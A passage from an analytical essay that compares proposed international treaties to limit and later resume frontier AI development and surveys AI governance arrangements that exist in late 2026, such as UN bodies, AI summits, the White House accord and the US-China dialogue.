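Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the limits once researchers have solved alignment problems reliably for years, experts agree that the methods work, governments can control misuse and the spread of models, and a single, globally monitored project is ready to proceed carefully. Finke grades possible conditions by how well they capture the real danger, how easily members could verify them, how much freedom they leave governments, and whether earlier treaties support them.

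| Condition for loosening the limits | Captures the danger | Easy to verify | Leaves governments free | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Progress in safety research and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| No condition at all | Medium | High | Low | Medium |

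No condition scores high on both of the first two criteria. A count of incidents is easy to check, but someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause incidents on purpose, and a period without incidents under the limits would not prove that AI was safe without them. A council of experts could judge progress in safety research more directly. But its members might care most about extinction while a government cared more about unemployment, and few governments would let outsiders decide which risks matter most.

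Finke therefore recommends putting the limits in place first and choosing the conditions later. A new organisation would have five years to propose them. If the members couldn't agree on its proposal, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Finke adapts the idea from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members promised research and cooperation before they settled on limits. Finke reverses that order because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer was thinning.

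Finke's plan gives bargaining power to a government eager to resume, which can reject the conditions, refuse an extension and wait for the agreement to end. Scher and colleagues' draft gives it to the more cautious of the United States and China, because the limits stay until both agree to lift them. Finke suggests letting some of the members decide for all, but a great power is unlikely to accept that unless it belongs to the deciding group.

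The plans also differ on withdrawal. Finke would let a country leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its interests. The fastest any frontier data centre has been built is about four months, so members would have time to respond if an outsider acquired enough chips to compete. Scher and colleagues would require a year's notice, and the departing country would have to hand over or disable its large groups of chips. It would also remain open to attack if it later tried to build superintelligence. A country determined to leave would probably ignore these duties, as North Korea ignored the objections to its departure from the NPT. Finke's clause is easier to accept but gives the other members less time to react. That may matter, because in Gan's model even a two-month delay in restarting shortens the period in which both sides would cooperate.

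### Would it give too much power to too few?

Governments that track researchers, gather chips in a few places and monitor what people compute could use the same powers against their critics. Scher and colleagues concede this but argue that the present course is more dangerous, because one to ten people might end up controlling the first superintelligence. They would reduce the risk of abuse by defining the powers narrowly, making their use public, and requiring several countries to act together.

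Their reply is persuasive if the alternative is a race to superintelligence. It is less persuasive to someone who thinks superintelligence is far off, or who prefers milder rules such as audits and licences, which need less surveillance. The safeguards would also depend partly on China's government, which already uses AI to monitor its citizens.

A related objection is that an agreement would protect the countries that are ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues think their own NPT+ option would inevitably divide the world into "haves" and "have-nots". They would soften this by giving everyone access to advanced AI over the internet, without handing over the models or chips. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) includes a promise to share the benefits of safe AI, but leaves the creation of an enforcement agency to later negotiations "in good faith". Countries without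 nuclear weapons have reason to distrust that phrase, because the nuclear powers used it when they promised to disarm.

Scher and colleagues' draft is fairer in one respect, since the leaders would have to stop too. But they would keep the models they had already trained, while nobody else could train equally capable ones. The United States and China could also veto every important decision, and would choose which other countries to admit to the council. Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement can work without those two, and that a small council can act quickly. Both points are true, but they only give the leaders a reason to sign.

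NPT+ would require less of the leading states, but its main limitation is that it would keep dangerous AI from small states and private groups while the great powers continued to race. Emery-Xu and colleagues say this would be enough if the danger levelled off as safety methods improved, but not if builders were tempted to take new risks with each more powerful system. They also consider an international monopoly, in which one organisation would do all the most advanced work, as the Acheson-Lilienthal plan intended for uranium. Inspection would be easier, but governments would have to hand over a technology they regard as vital to their security. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that it is too early to say which option is most feasible.

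### What exists in late 2026

| Arrangement | What it does | What it can require |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Forty experts report each year on the evidence about AI | Nothing |
| UN Global Dialogue | Governments exchange views, in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027 | Nothing |
| UN Security Council | Heard from Altman and Amodei in September 2026 | Could bind every country, if no permanent member objects |
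| Council of Europe convention | Applies human rights and the rule of law to AI | Laws and risk assessments in countries that ratify it |
| AI summits | Produce declarations and company promises | Nothing |
| US-China dialogue | Provides talks and a channel for reporting incidents | Nothing beyond what the two governments choose |
| White House accord | Six companies promise internal controls and outside audits | Nothing enforceable in court |

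The General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue in 2025 and excluded military AI from both. The panel can summarise research but can't tell governments what to do. Even so, the United States voted against the list of its members in February 2026. A respected panel could still help establish whether experts agree that AI is safe enough for development to continue, which is the hardest condition to verify in any agreement.

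The UN has discussed autonomous weapons for much longer. Renata Dwan, of the UN Foundation, recalls in Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* that a human rights expert raised the problem there in 2013. Thirteen years later, governments have no binding treaty on these weapons, and the latest attempt to negotiate one has suffered a setback. The same discussion describes a sharp split between rich and poor countries over what makes AI dangerous. A treaty to prevent superintelligence might avoid part of this trouble if only two countries had to agree at first, but they would face the same split as soon as they asked others to join.

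The Security Council has the legal power to impose limits on every country, as it did with Resolution 1540. But the United States, China and Russia can each veto a resolution, so the council could only confirm what those three had already accepted.

The Council of Europe's convention, which opened for signature in 2024, is the first binding international treaty on AI. The United States signed it that year, but signing does not bind a country until it ratifies. The convention exempts national security and defence, lets each government decide how to cover private companies, and sets no limit on training AI models. It could require a country to protect people from a biased welfare algorithm, but not to stop a company from building a more powerful model.

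The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. At the 2024 Seoul summit, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that they would set themselves. That is closer to accepting a limit than any government has come. But no outsider can enforce the promise, and Anthropic's retreat from its own pause pledge shows how easily a company can revise its rules. In Paris, the United States and Britain refused to sign even the general declaration.

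President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. Each company is to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. The accord does not slow anyone down and has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". Its auditors could still help a later agreement, because they would learn how to check a frontier developer from the inside.

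The dialogue between the United States and China matters most, since every serious proposal requires both countries to take part. After Trump and Xi met in September, their governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing exchange on advanced AI, with the next round due by November. The dialogue is not known to have produced any limit on AI development, and Anthropic and OpenAI were still publishing proposals for one on 30 November.

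Scher and colleagues describe a possible path to their treaty, which shows roughly how far off it is. In the first stage, the American and Chinese leaders would promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, banks or hospitals, and officials would begin to track chips. In the second, the two governments would set up secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important systems and data centres, and notify each other before very large training runs. They would not negotiate limits or test inspections until the third stage. The incident channel belongs to the second stage, but the two countries have not made the first-stage promise about cyberattacks and do not exchange the yearly reports.

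Advance notice of training runs would be a modest next step. Like the warnings that the United States and Russia still exchange before certain missile launches, it would not require inspectors or oblige anyone to slow down. But it might make closely matched rivals less careful, as the model by Armstrong and his co-authors suggests, so it would be safest once the two governments have begun negotiating a limit.
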